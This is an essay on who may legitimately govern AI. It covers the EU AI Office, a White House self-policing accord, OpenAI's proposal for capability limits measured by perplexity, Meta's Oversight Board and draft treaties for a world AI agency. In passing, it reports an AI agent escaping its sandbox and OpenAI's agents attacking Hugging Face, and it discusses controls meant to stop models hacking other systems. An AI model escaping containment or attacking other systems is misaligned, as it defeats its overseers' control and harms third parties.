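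The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of democratic legitimacy. Decisions have input legitimacy if they reflect what people want, as expressed through participation such as voting, and output legitimacy if they effectively serve people's common interests. He described these with Abraham Lincoln's phrases, government "by the people" and "for the people". Scharpf thought majority rule needs a strong shared identity, because a losing minority must trust the majority not to exploit it. He believed Europeans did not have enough of this identity, so the European Union had to rely mainly on results and should stay within the subjects where it could deliver them.

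So far the AI Office has few results. It has sent requests and held talks, but by early December 2026 it had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Even a successful AI regulator would find its success hard to prove, since nobody sees the accidents it prevented. Good results can also disappear quickly, and a body that relies on them alone then has little else to appeal to. After the euro crisis, Scharpf argued that the Union's management of the currency had failed by the standard of output as well as input.

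### Scrap metal and short selling

European law has limited the delegation of powers since a 1958 Court of Justice ruling on a scrap metal scheme. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels run the scheme, which was meant to even out the price of scrap. They calculated how much each steelmaker owed, and an Italian firm called Meroni challenged its bill. The Court annulled the decision that ordered Meroni to pay. It held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court could check against objective criteria. The High Authority could not delegate wide discretion to make economic policy, because a body that was not responsible for the choices would then be making them.

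The Court applied this doctrine more generously on 22 January 2014. Union law allowed an agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, to respond to emergencies by banning short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. The United Kingdom argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court disagreed, because the agency could step in only if a threat to financial stability crossed borders and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. The agency also had to weigh factors specified in the law, consult other bodies and review each ban at least every three months. Deciding whether short selling threatens financial stability still takes considerable judgement, so the ruling permits more discretion than the language of 1958 suggests.

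The *Meroni* doctrine does not stop the AI Office from using its powers, because the office is part of the Commission, and the legislators gave those powers directly to the Commission. The doctrine would matter if the Union created a separate AI agency to get closer to Majone's ideal. After the 2014 judgment, such an agency could probably suspend a model temporarily under detailed criteria, but it could not decide for itself how much AI risk Europeans should accept.

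The Union's treaties also limit the Commission's own discretion. Legislators must settle the essential elements of a law and may let the Commission change only the rest. The European Commission (2025) lists the computing threshold among the parts of the AI Act that it can change without a new law, though the Parliament or the Council can block such a change. The Commission could not redefine systemic risk or double the maximum fine in this way.

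The emergency power to keep a model off the market comes closer to exceeding the Commission's authority. The Commission put it in its own procedural rules, citing two articles that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines. A developer might tell the Court that the Commission had granted itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's sale. That is a reasonable answer, but Article 93 provides for requests, while the July rules allow immediate orders. The difference would matter to a company with a product ready to launch.

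### Does Europe have a democratic deficit?

Critics have complained for decades that European voters have too little control over the Union. *In Defence of the "Democratic Deficit"* (2002), by the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, argues that they compare it with an ideal democracy instead of real ones. National governments and a directly elected parliament control the Union's laws, and most important decisions need broad agreement. The Union is also most active in areas that national democracies often leave to unelected officials, such as central banking, competition policy and technical regulation. Voters care more about taxes, pensions, schools and health care, which remain mostly national.

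The philosopher Andreas Føllesdal and the political scientist Simon Hix replied in *Why There Is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006). They accepted many of Moravcsik's facts but thought he had left out political competition. In a democracy, an opposition offers different leaders and policies, and voters form their opinions partly by listening to the debate. European elections rarely work like this, because parties mostly fight them over national issues. Voters may seem uninterested in European regulation partly because nobody has offered them a choice about it. Føllesdal and Hix also disputed Majone's distinction, because most regulation creates some losers.

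Competition matters even if the Commission currently does what people want. A well-meaning ruler who faced no competition might also do what people want, but people would have no reliable way to correct the ruler's mistakes or find out about better policies.

Moravcsik has the better argument about the AI Office's daily work. Hardly anyone wants an election about whether a particular model passed its safety tests, and a vote would decide it badly. His argument is weaker on how much risk to accept in exchange for faster progress. A European who wanted stricter limits on AI in June 2024 would have struggled to know which party to support. Even a party that campaigned for them and won could not have introduced a bill in the Parliament, because only the Commission can normally propose laws. The 2026 amendment shows that elected politicians can revise the Act, but the Commission had written the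 first draft.

### A finding or a choice?

Whether this lack of choice matters for AI depends partly on how far "systemic risk" is a technical judgement, because voters have little to contribute to technical questions. Some of it is technical. Engineers can count the operations in a training run, and testers can find out whether a model helps a novice attack a power grid.

But the Act requires a "significant" impact, and measurement cannot settle what counts as significant. Two experts might agree that a model helps the novice succeed in one attempt out of fifty and still disagree about whether Europeans should accept that risk. The question is harder when the same model also helps hospitals. The Act also lists harms to both fundamental rights and public health, but does not specify how to weigh one against the other.

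The computing threshold is also a choice. Under the Act's recital 111 (on Mishcon de Reya's site), thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. Researchers can check whether they are. But a lower threshold catches more dangerous models and also burdens more harmless ones, so legislators had to decide which mistake was worse. By making the developer prove that a large model is safe, they treated missing a dangerous model as the worse mistake, as Rudner did with poisoned drugs.

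The Act also measures capability against the most advanced models. If every developer made its best model safer, some model would still be the most advanced and would still qualify. The Commission must also keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, so it might raise them as models improve and release an older model from the extra duties, even though that model would be as dangerous as before. The most advanced models are not necessarily the most dangerous, so regulating models by how advanced they are is a policy choice. Legislators may have good practical reasons for it, since the newest models are the least understood.

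Delegation therefore justifies some of the Commission's decisions better than others. Legislators chose the list of harms, the starting threshold and the burden of proof, and the Commission can apply these to a particular model much as a court applies a law. When it decides that an unusual model has an "equivalent" impact, it makes more of the political choice itself. Its authority to do so would be easier to defend if it published the level of risk it was using, so that the Parliament could object before the next case. A vote of the scientific panel would help with the facts, but a 31 to 29 vote on what was "significant" would mostly reflect differences in the experts' values.

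### People outside the Union

The Act applies to companies that put a general-purpose model on the Union's market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and most of their employees cannot vote in any European election. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies.

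There is a good justification for the Commission's authority over foreign companies, because any country may set safety rules for products sold within its borders. A foreign carmaker that dislikes Europe's brake standard can sell its cars elsewhere. The companies can also lobby the Commission and sue it in the EU courts in Luxembourg, which is more than most foreigners can do. Leaving a market of about 450 million people would be expensive, but that does not give a company the right to sell there on its own terms.

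The effects on people outside the EU are harder to justify. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules around the world without a treaty the "Brussels effect". If a company finds it cheaper to make one product than two, it may follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere. This is likely for safety measures that developers build into a model during training, since they would have to train a second model to leave them out. It is less likely for a recall, because a company can block European users and keep offering the model elsewhere. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from Europe, citing uncertainty about the rules.

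A student in Nairobi may thus use a more cautious chatbot because of a law that no Kenyan voted on. The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it would, taken literally, also give Europeans a vote in American elections, since an American decision not to regulate AI developers exposes people in Europe to danger too. No existing electorate could meet that standard, and designing a worldwide one raises its own problems. When Europeans regulate their own market, they are mainly protecting themselves against decisions that they had no vote on either.

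But the Union's right to protect itself doesn't excuse ignoring people elsewhere. The Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the Union's market, and the scientific panel may send an alert about a concrete danger only if that danger exists "at Union level". When the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, it asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. It would have much weaker grounds to act against a model that endangered only Kenya's banks. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for firms that build products on someone else's model, so a Kenyan bank that was only a victim could not use it. The Union could accept complaints from such victims and publish how its orders would affect people abroad, without giving foreigners a vote.

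## Limits that AI developers set for one another

The European Commission can fine an American AI developer, but the American government has so far preferred to let developers supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an agreement in which the companies promised to control their own models. Two months later OpenAI proposed that developers also agree on how capable those models may become. Both arrangements rely on self-binding, in which a firm commits itself to limits by promising to keep them. If Leo XIV is right that such companies are now the highest level of power in digital life, their promises affect many people who had no part in making them.

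### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined the agreement, called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work. A committee of each company's board will evaluate the auditors' reports. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) adds that the controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that the staff in charge should have enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems.

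Checking whether controls work does not show whether they are strict enough, so a company could pass an audit by reliably carrying out a weak policy. Public companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law sets what those auditors must examine, and regulators can punish them for bad work. Under the accord, the auditors report to directors of the company they examined.

A company that breaks its promise faces no specific consequence. The accord "is not legally enforceable", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, and Trump called it "morally binding" instead. He suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he omitted the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies that mislead consumers and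 so would be an obvious agency to act against a developer that broke a public promise.

A "morally binding" promise to hire an auditor gives a company a reason to do so even if it comes to think audits are useless, just as the club member has a reason to leave the telephone outside the dining room. But whoever receives a promise can cancel it. Thomas Hobbes concluded in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone bound only to himself is not bound at all, because he can release himself whenever he likes. If the companies made their promise to one another, they could all agree to drop it. If they made it to the president, he or a successor could release them. The promise would be firmest if they had made it to the public, but the public has no agreed way to complain that a company has broken it, or to refuse a company that asks to be released.

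### Measuring how capable a model may be

The accord does not limit how powerful a model may become. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such a limit on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes's short commentary of the same title (2026) quotes the post's two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to say the same.

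They suggested perplexity as the shared measure. A language model gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. To score the model, researchers take the probability *p* that it gave to each word that actually came next, and average −ln *p* over the text. This average is the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

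OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own scores a few days earlier, and they show a serious weakness in the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not capture. A 2023 agreement to go no further than GPT-4's score would hardly have slowed developers until 2026. Scores also depend on how a company divides text into pieces and which texts it uses, so different companies' scores are hard to compare.

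Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. He argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company that had reached its limit in the first stage could spend its money on the second and still end up with a much stronger model.

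The two companies are closer than this suggests. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, the limits would draw on loss "and other measurements", and each developer would promise not to cross one until it had reached a certain milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Both companies accept that developers should hold back until they can oversee what they build. A better measure might settle most of their disagreement, but not the question of where to put the limit, because, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's graph, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

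### Who decides, and who can object

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes concludes that the proposal is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, because a limit that can move only after a company meets a condition still restrains the company until then. But the criticism is fair if the company itself decides when it has met the condition.

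Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI's leaders took a similar view in *Governance of superintelligence*, the 2023 post that called for an AI version of the nuclear inspectorate. They argued that the world's population should set the limits on AI democratically, but admitted that they did not yet know how to arrange this. More than three years later, OpenAI has a possible unit for measuring how far AI exceeds human intelligence, but still no procedure by which society could choose the limit.

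Without such a procedure, the developers would choose the limit themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing AI futures* says that "no one company or oligopoly" should control the basic architecture of human society. Half a dozen firms that agreed among themselves on how intelligent AI may become would be close to such an oligopoly, even if they meant well. Competition law usually forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, because such agreements tend to benefit producers at their customers' expense. A safety limit may deserve an exception, but someone other than the developers should grant it.

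Outsiders also cannot judge safeguards without seeing them. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk teams have, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The independent evaluator METR, for example, recently studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had in the period to October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

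Anthropic explained that the missing details could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, as much about safety as about commerce, but readers must trust METR's conclusions without being able to follow its reasoning. They at least know that METR carried out a review, as Buchanan and Keohane's used-car buyer would know that a mechanic had inspected the car. METR had also insisted on the right to disclose that there were redactions. A regulator could see such evidence in confidence without the company deciding how much of it to pass on.

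So far, other AI experts have been best able to contest a limit. On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its scores, and Kaplan published them four days later, though he may have planned to do so anyway. Everybody else mostly has to wait for harm and then sue. The class action against OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face relies on legislation rather than on anything the company promised.

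### Meta's Oversight Board

The technology company Meta has already given outsiders the power to overrule it. It faced constant criticism for what it removed from its platforms and what it left up. In 2018, when the company was still called Facebook, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested something like a supreme court for these disputes. The company published a charter for the Oversight Board in 2019, after consulting experts and users in many countries, and put 130 million dollars into an irrevocable trust to pay for it. It chose the first four co-chairs and then selected the other early members with them. They included judges, journalists, human rights lawyers and a former prime minister of Denmark. Meta added another 150 million dollars in 2022.

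This arrangement solves part of Hobbes's problem. Meta cannot release itself from a ruling, take back the money in the trust or dismiss a member over a decision it dislikes. It also cannot change the charter unless the trustees and a majority of the Board agree. But the money eventually runs out, and Meta decides whether to provide more.

| Subject | What the Board's view counts for |
|---|---|
| Whether a particular post stays up | Binds Meta, unless carrying out the decision could break the law |
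| Identical posts in a similar context | Meta applies the decision where it considers this feasible |
| Meta's rules on content | Advice, to which Meta must reply in public |
| How Meta designs its products and ranks posts | Advice at most |

By the end of 2021, users had sent the Board more than a million appeals. It had decided twenty cases, which it picks partly for their difficulty, and overturned Meta in fourteen. Its influence came mostly through its advice. By the Board's own count, which is generous because it includes unfinished work, Meta has acted on about three quarters of its recommendations, for example by telling more users which rule they had broken.

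The Board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook had suspended indefinitely after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The Board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite one, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. Facebook had also refused to answer several of the Board's questions, and the Board later complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment.

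A case from Cambodia shows the limits of the Board's power. In 2023 it ordered Meta to take down a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him. In January 2025 Meta made much larger changes, ending its American fact-checking programme and loosening its rules on hateful speech. The Board could only object afterwards that the company had acted hastily and outside its regular procedure.

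Meta has obeyed rulings that cost it little, such as an order to take down one video, and kept the important decisions for itself. An order not to release a model could cost an AI developer billions. No leading developer has given an outside board the power to issue one, and Meta's example gives little reason to expect that any will. The Board also usually acts after a post has appeared, when Meta can still correct most mistakes. A board for AI would have to decide before a dangerous training run, with much less evidence and perhaps no chance to correct an error.

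Still, the Board is a better model than the White House accord in some ways. It publishes its reasons, hears appeals from ordinary users, and judges Meta by international human rights standards as well as the company's own rules. It would do fairly well on the openness that Buchanan and Keohane's Complex Standard demands. An AI developer could copy these features without government help.

### What a promise can justify

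One argument for letting developers set limits is that they see dangerous behaviour first and know which tests are unreliable. Trump told reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. But what a developer's staff know doesn't always reach the people who make its decisions. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives pressed for faster testing.

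Companies can also act quickly. In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Constantin quotes the company as saying it did so "at a real competitive cost". A legislature could not have reacted in time. The pause is the best evidence that self-restraint can be more than publicity. It also explains why OpenAI wants shared limits, since a cautious company falls behind any rival that keeps going. But a company can end a pause just as quickly, and the pressure to do so grows as rivals catch up.

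A company does not need anyone's permission to limit itself. Nobody has a right that OpenAI train the largest model it can, so a promise to train a smaller one wrongs no one. But that promise only gives others authority to hold the company to its limit, and does not entitle the company to do whatever the limit allows. If the drivers in an illegal street race agree not to exceed 150 kilometres an hour, each has a reason to stay below that speed and the others may complain if one of them breaks the agreement, but none of them gains the right to drive past a school at 149.

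A shared limit on AI likewise binds the developers not to exceed a certain level and expresses their judgement that the risk below it is acceptable. The people who would bear the risk never accepted that judgement, and a promise between other people cannot oblige them to. Nor does it oblige a developer that never signed to keep to the limit. No Chinese company signed the White House accord, so if one builds a more powerful model than the signatories would allow themselves, they can object that the model is dangerous but not that the company has disobeyed them.

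Companies often expose strangers to risk without asking each of them, as a defender might point out, but carmakers, for example, do so under safety laws that they did not write. Where no such law exists, a developer has to use its own judgement, and it may do so more or less responsibly. However, having to decide because nobody else has does not by itself give the developer a right to have others respect its decision.

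### Better than nothing?

Supporters of the accord can accept all this and still defend it, because governments have not set limits of their own and the realistic alternative for now may be no limits at all. Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, but acknowledges that it leaves questions open. Zuckerberg described it as "a start", and the accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Lefkowitz defends flawed international institutions in a similar way, arguing that refusing to rely on them means rejecting something good because it is not perfect.

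This argument is convincing as a reason for companies to keep their promises and for others to insist that they do. An audit with no legal force can still uncover a fault, and legislators can later copy methods that worked. It would be perverse to want OpenAI to skip its pauses just because Congress hasn't required them.

The argument is weaker if the promises take the place of law, and the history so far is not encouraging. O'Brien and Miller reported in 2023 that seven companies, in an earlier set of White House commitments, had promised security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". Those commitments were meant to last until Congress passed a law. Three years later Congress is still deadlocked, and several of the same companies have promised outside checks again. On the day he signed the new accord, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development. Members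 of Congress disagree about AI for many other reasons, so it would be unfair to blame the deadlock on the 2023 promises. But a politician who opposes regulation can now point to the accord as proof that companies are dealing with the problem.

Developers could write their promises in ways that reduce this danger. They could give the arrangement an end date, so that it lapses publicly unless someone defends renewing it, and promise not to lobby against laws that would require the same steps. Each company could also remain free to lower its own limit at any time, since that imposes no new risk on anyone, but raise it only after publishing its evidence and getting the agreement of a body that it neither pays nor appoints. Altman and Brockman's proposal leaves room for such a body, but none exists today.

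## A world agency with power to stop AI projects

Governments would probably have to create any body that AI developers neither pay nor appoint. Campaigners, researchers and the UN Secretary-General have all proposed such bodies, and the most powerful of these could order any developer in the world to end a training run. On the democratic account of authority, its orders would be legitimate only if the people subject to it had some share in controlling it.

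No such agency is close to existing. At the United Nations in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. A day later President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre recounts in *Statement* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that wants governments to license AI companies. But if governments became frightened enough to act, they would probably start from an existing draft, so the details of those drafts matter.

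### Who would give the order

The most detailed draft is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its writers say they are not experts in international law and offer it as an illustration. The treaty would prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and would create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce the ban.

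Member states would forbid any training run of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. Before a run of 10^22 to 10^24 operations, a government would have to send the training code to the agency and let the agency's staff see the data. The agency could refuse permission, or order a pause later if the model showed worrying abilities. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored building.

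Each member would have one vote in a conference that set overall policy and the budget. A council of fifteen would make most of the important decisions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have permanent seats without a veto, and the conference would elect the other ten members. The council would appoint a Director-General to run the agency.

| Decision | Who takes it | Votes needed |
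|---|---|---|
| Pausing a reported training run | The agency | None specified |
| Tightening the limits in an emergency | The Director-General | None for the first thirty days |
| Keeping the tighter limits | The council | A majority of those voting |
| Inspecting a suspicious site | The council | A majority |
| Exempting a use such as medical technology | The council | Two thirds |
| Changing the treaty's purposes | All member states | Unanimity |
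| Attacking a data centre to prevent superintelligence | Any member state | None, though the council reviews the attack afterwards |

The council could meet with only ten members present, so six governments could keep an emergency limit in force for everyone. A member state with a complaint would take it to the same council, which could order a state that had broken the treaty to give up chips, or recommend an attack on it. The draft provides no higher court and gives companies no right of appeal. A company that received a stop order could only hope that a national court would review how its government had carried out the order, as European judges did for Kadi.

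MIRI researchers published a different design in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same two thresholds but gives control to a council with two initial members, the United States and China. Other powerful states might join later. The researchers' reasons are practical: these countries lead in AI, and a small council can change the rules quickly. When Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published the proposal in conference proceedings in July, they still thought the political will for it did not exist.

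Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also wants a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), an article for *Time*, Miotti urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, which remains a campaign proposal, would prohibit superintelligence for twenty years. An international commission would set limits on training, a joint laboratory would do the most advanced research, and a tribunal would settle disputes. A separate tribunal is better than a council that judges complaints about its own decisions, but the plan would depend heavily on national regulators. If a government pressed its regulator to overlook a small breach and then a larger one, a laboratory could move towards superintelligence while the official reports looked normal.

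The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), published by Just Security in November, that mutual restraint is rational for both the United States and China, the two leading countries. They follow it with *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026). If they are right about the two countries' interests, Washington and Beijing might keep an agreement without a higher authority to enforce it. But an agreement that suits two governments gives a third no reason to obey it, and MIRI's two-member council has the same problem.

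China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn. China left the voting rules and other arrangements to talks with countries that wanted to join. It emphasised coordinating rules and sharing technology with poorer countries, and did not ask for power to stop training runs. Such an organization may attract governments that mainly fear being left behind, but it would do little to protect them from a dangerous project elsewhere.

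UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December 2026, made the most recent proposal on 23 November at a summit in Barbados. allAfrica (2026) reports that he asked governments to begin talks on a framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent oversight of advanced models. He wants them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His proposal does not specify who the overseers would be, how they would vote or whether a company could appeal.

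### What a share in control means

These proposals mostly start from what would prevent a disaster. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Erman and Furendal (2024) warn that people who focus on outcomes can overlook how an institution reaches its decisions. They hold that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much of today's global AI governance lacks important properties it needs to be legitimate. On their view, an agency could lack the right to give orders even if it stopped every dangerous project.

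The philosopher James Bohman also wrote about a democratic minimum. He thought people needed at least the power to start a discussion about the rules they live under, and that being consulted by officials was not enough. The MIRI draft gives this power only to governments. Any member state may propose an amendment, and the others must consider it if a third of them agree to. A computer scientist in a democracy could press the government to propose one, but one in a dictatorship would have no safe way to do so. The agency would fall below Bohman's minimum for that person, even if it worked well.

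Erman and Furendal also distinguish governance of AI from governance by AI, and argue that handing certain kinds of decisions to AI would make governance less legitimate. An agency that monitored thousands of data centers might be tempted to let an AI system decide which training runs to shut down. A system that only flagged suspicious runs for human inspectors would be easier to defend.

A democrat must also say who should share control. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say. Guterres relied on a version of this in Barbados when he said that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, as EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people who must obey the rules. Suppose that a ban on large training runs delays a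 new medicine that a patient in Lagos needs. The all-affected principle gives the patient a say, but the all-subjected principle does so only if Nigeria has joined the treaty and its rules apply there.

The all-affected principle is often circular, because a body's decision determines whom it affects, so nobody can list the voters beforehand. This is much less of a problem when the danger is to everyone. Every human being has an interest in whether an agency permits a project that might kill them, whichever way it decides, so it is clear who the voters are, though there are more than eight billion of them.

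Scherz uses both principles in *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*. People whom an institution expects to obey its rules need some share in writing them. Outsiders have a weaker claim, because the institution asks them only not to interfere. But if its rules do drastic harm to outsiders, this counts against its legitimacy and gives even its members less reason to comply.

Scherz wants institutions with more political power to meet stricter standards of accountability, participation and human rights. By political power she means the power to set binding rules, including applying and sometimes enforcing them. It increases with what she calls scope, domain sensitivity, applicability and impact. An agency like the one in the MIRI draft would have a great deal of it. The agency would limit training and decide which AI research to ban, and members would have to stop people from publishing, teaching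 or funding that research. Its staff could interview scientists who used to work in the field and monitor their whereabouts. Even so, Scherz doesn't demand a world democracy. She thinks democracy will mainly remain within states for now, and that international institutions should protect it there instead of copying it.

The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that an international organization could be democratic. In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), he argued that even citizens of established democracies have little control over foreign policy, because the questions are remote and complicated and people mostly leave them to their leaders. He saw no reason to expect citizens to have more control over an even more distant organization. A larger political unit can deal with larger problems but gives each citizen less influence. If everyone alive spoke for one minute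 in a world assembly, the speeches would take about 15,600 years. Dahl thought we should call these organizations bureaucratic bargaining systems and weigh the loss of democracy against their benefits.

If Erman and Furendal are right about what legitimacy requires and Dahl is right about what is possible, no world agency can have the right to stop an AI project. We could respond by accepting a very low minimum standard for legitimacy. Scherz's approach suggests a better response, which is to remove any powers the agency does not strictly need. An agency that inspected chips but did not track scientists would be easier to justify. But it would still need the power to stop a training run, so it would have to be subject to some form of control that people could reasonably accept.

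### Counting the votes

Most people could have that control only through their governments' votes, and how much they had would depend on how the agency divided those votes. Suppose that all 193 UN members joined and that a simple majority could order a project to stop. The population figures here are UN estimates for 2025, from *World Population Prospects 2024*, and the share of computing power comes from the UN scientific panel.

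| Votes follow | Smallest group that could carry a majority | Its share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| States, with one vote each | The 97 least populous states | About 3.4 per cent |
| Population | India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | About 51 per cent |
| Computing capacity | The United States alone, with three quarters of the total | About 4 per cent |

The 97 least populous states, from Tuvalu to Israel, make up a simple majority and have about 283 million inhabitants. Even a two-thirds majority, which takes 129 states, could represent less than 9 per cent of humanity. In practice the smallest states would hardly ever vote together, since they include Norway, Eritrea and Singapore. But one vote per state gives a Barbadian about 5,200 times as much weight as an Indian, which is hard to reconcile with treating people as equals.

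Small states still have a good case for equal votes, because they would otherwise have almost no influence. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained that small states often get no chance to comment on rules that affect them. The UN's AI dialogue in July 2026 was the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

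Giving countries votes in proportion to their population would treat people more equally on paper, but governments would cast those votes. The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, estimated in 2025 that 72 per cent of people live under autocratic governments. China's vote, for example, would be weighted for 1.4 billion people who could not choose their government.

The International Monetary Fund already weights votes by money, much as an AI agency might weight them by computing capacity. The Fund's most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, can block them. In an AI agency with votes based on computing capacity, the country with the most to lose from a stop order could decide all votes alone, not just block some of them. A majority of votes could also represent nearly as small a share of humanity as in the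 worst case under one state, one vote.

One compromise is to give each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population. The British scientist Lionel Penrose worked out in 1946 that this would give citizens of large and small countries equal influence. If *n* people vote and each is equally likely to go either way, the chance that one person's vote decides the result is about √(2/(π*n*)). This chance falls with the square root of the population, so the country's votes should rise at the same rate to compensate. India would then have about 72 times as many votes as Barbados. The calculation assumes that people vote independently of one another and that governments follow the result, and neither is true of a dictatorship.

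Governments could also require two majorities. Most decisions in the Council of the European Union need 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. The same rule at the world level would prevent both the 97 small states and the seven large ones from acting alone. But India and China, with about 35 per cent of the world's people, could together block almost anything. A rule that made it hard to order a stop would also let a dangerous project continue whenever governments disagreed. Governments might therefore require fewer votes for a short pause than for a lasting ban.

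### Does grave danger lower the standard?

Supporters of a strong agency may think there is no time for these refinements. MIRI's *Summary* of the two-country agreement says that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. Supporters could argue that such a danger justifies acting without a vote, just as a passenger who sees a child on the railway line may pull the emergency brake without consulting the other passengers.

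The passenger, however, has a right only to stop the train once, and will have to explain what happened. The agency would claim a lasting power to give orders, and many of the people receiving those orders would see no emergency.

The emergency argument also has a logical problem. It holds that an agency is justified if the harm of a catastrophe, multiplied by the amount the agency reduces its probability, outweighs the agency's drawbacks, including the risk that it abuses its power. If the harm is large enough, the product outweighs almost any drawback, even if the reduction is tiny. But the same calculation would then justify any agency that reduced the danger slightly, including one controlled by a dictator. To choose between two agencies, we have to compare them with each other. If they would prevent a catastrophe equally well and only one lets a judge review its orders, the size of the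 danger is no reason to prefer the one without the judge.

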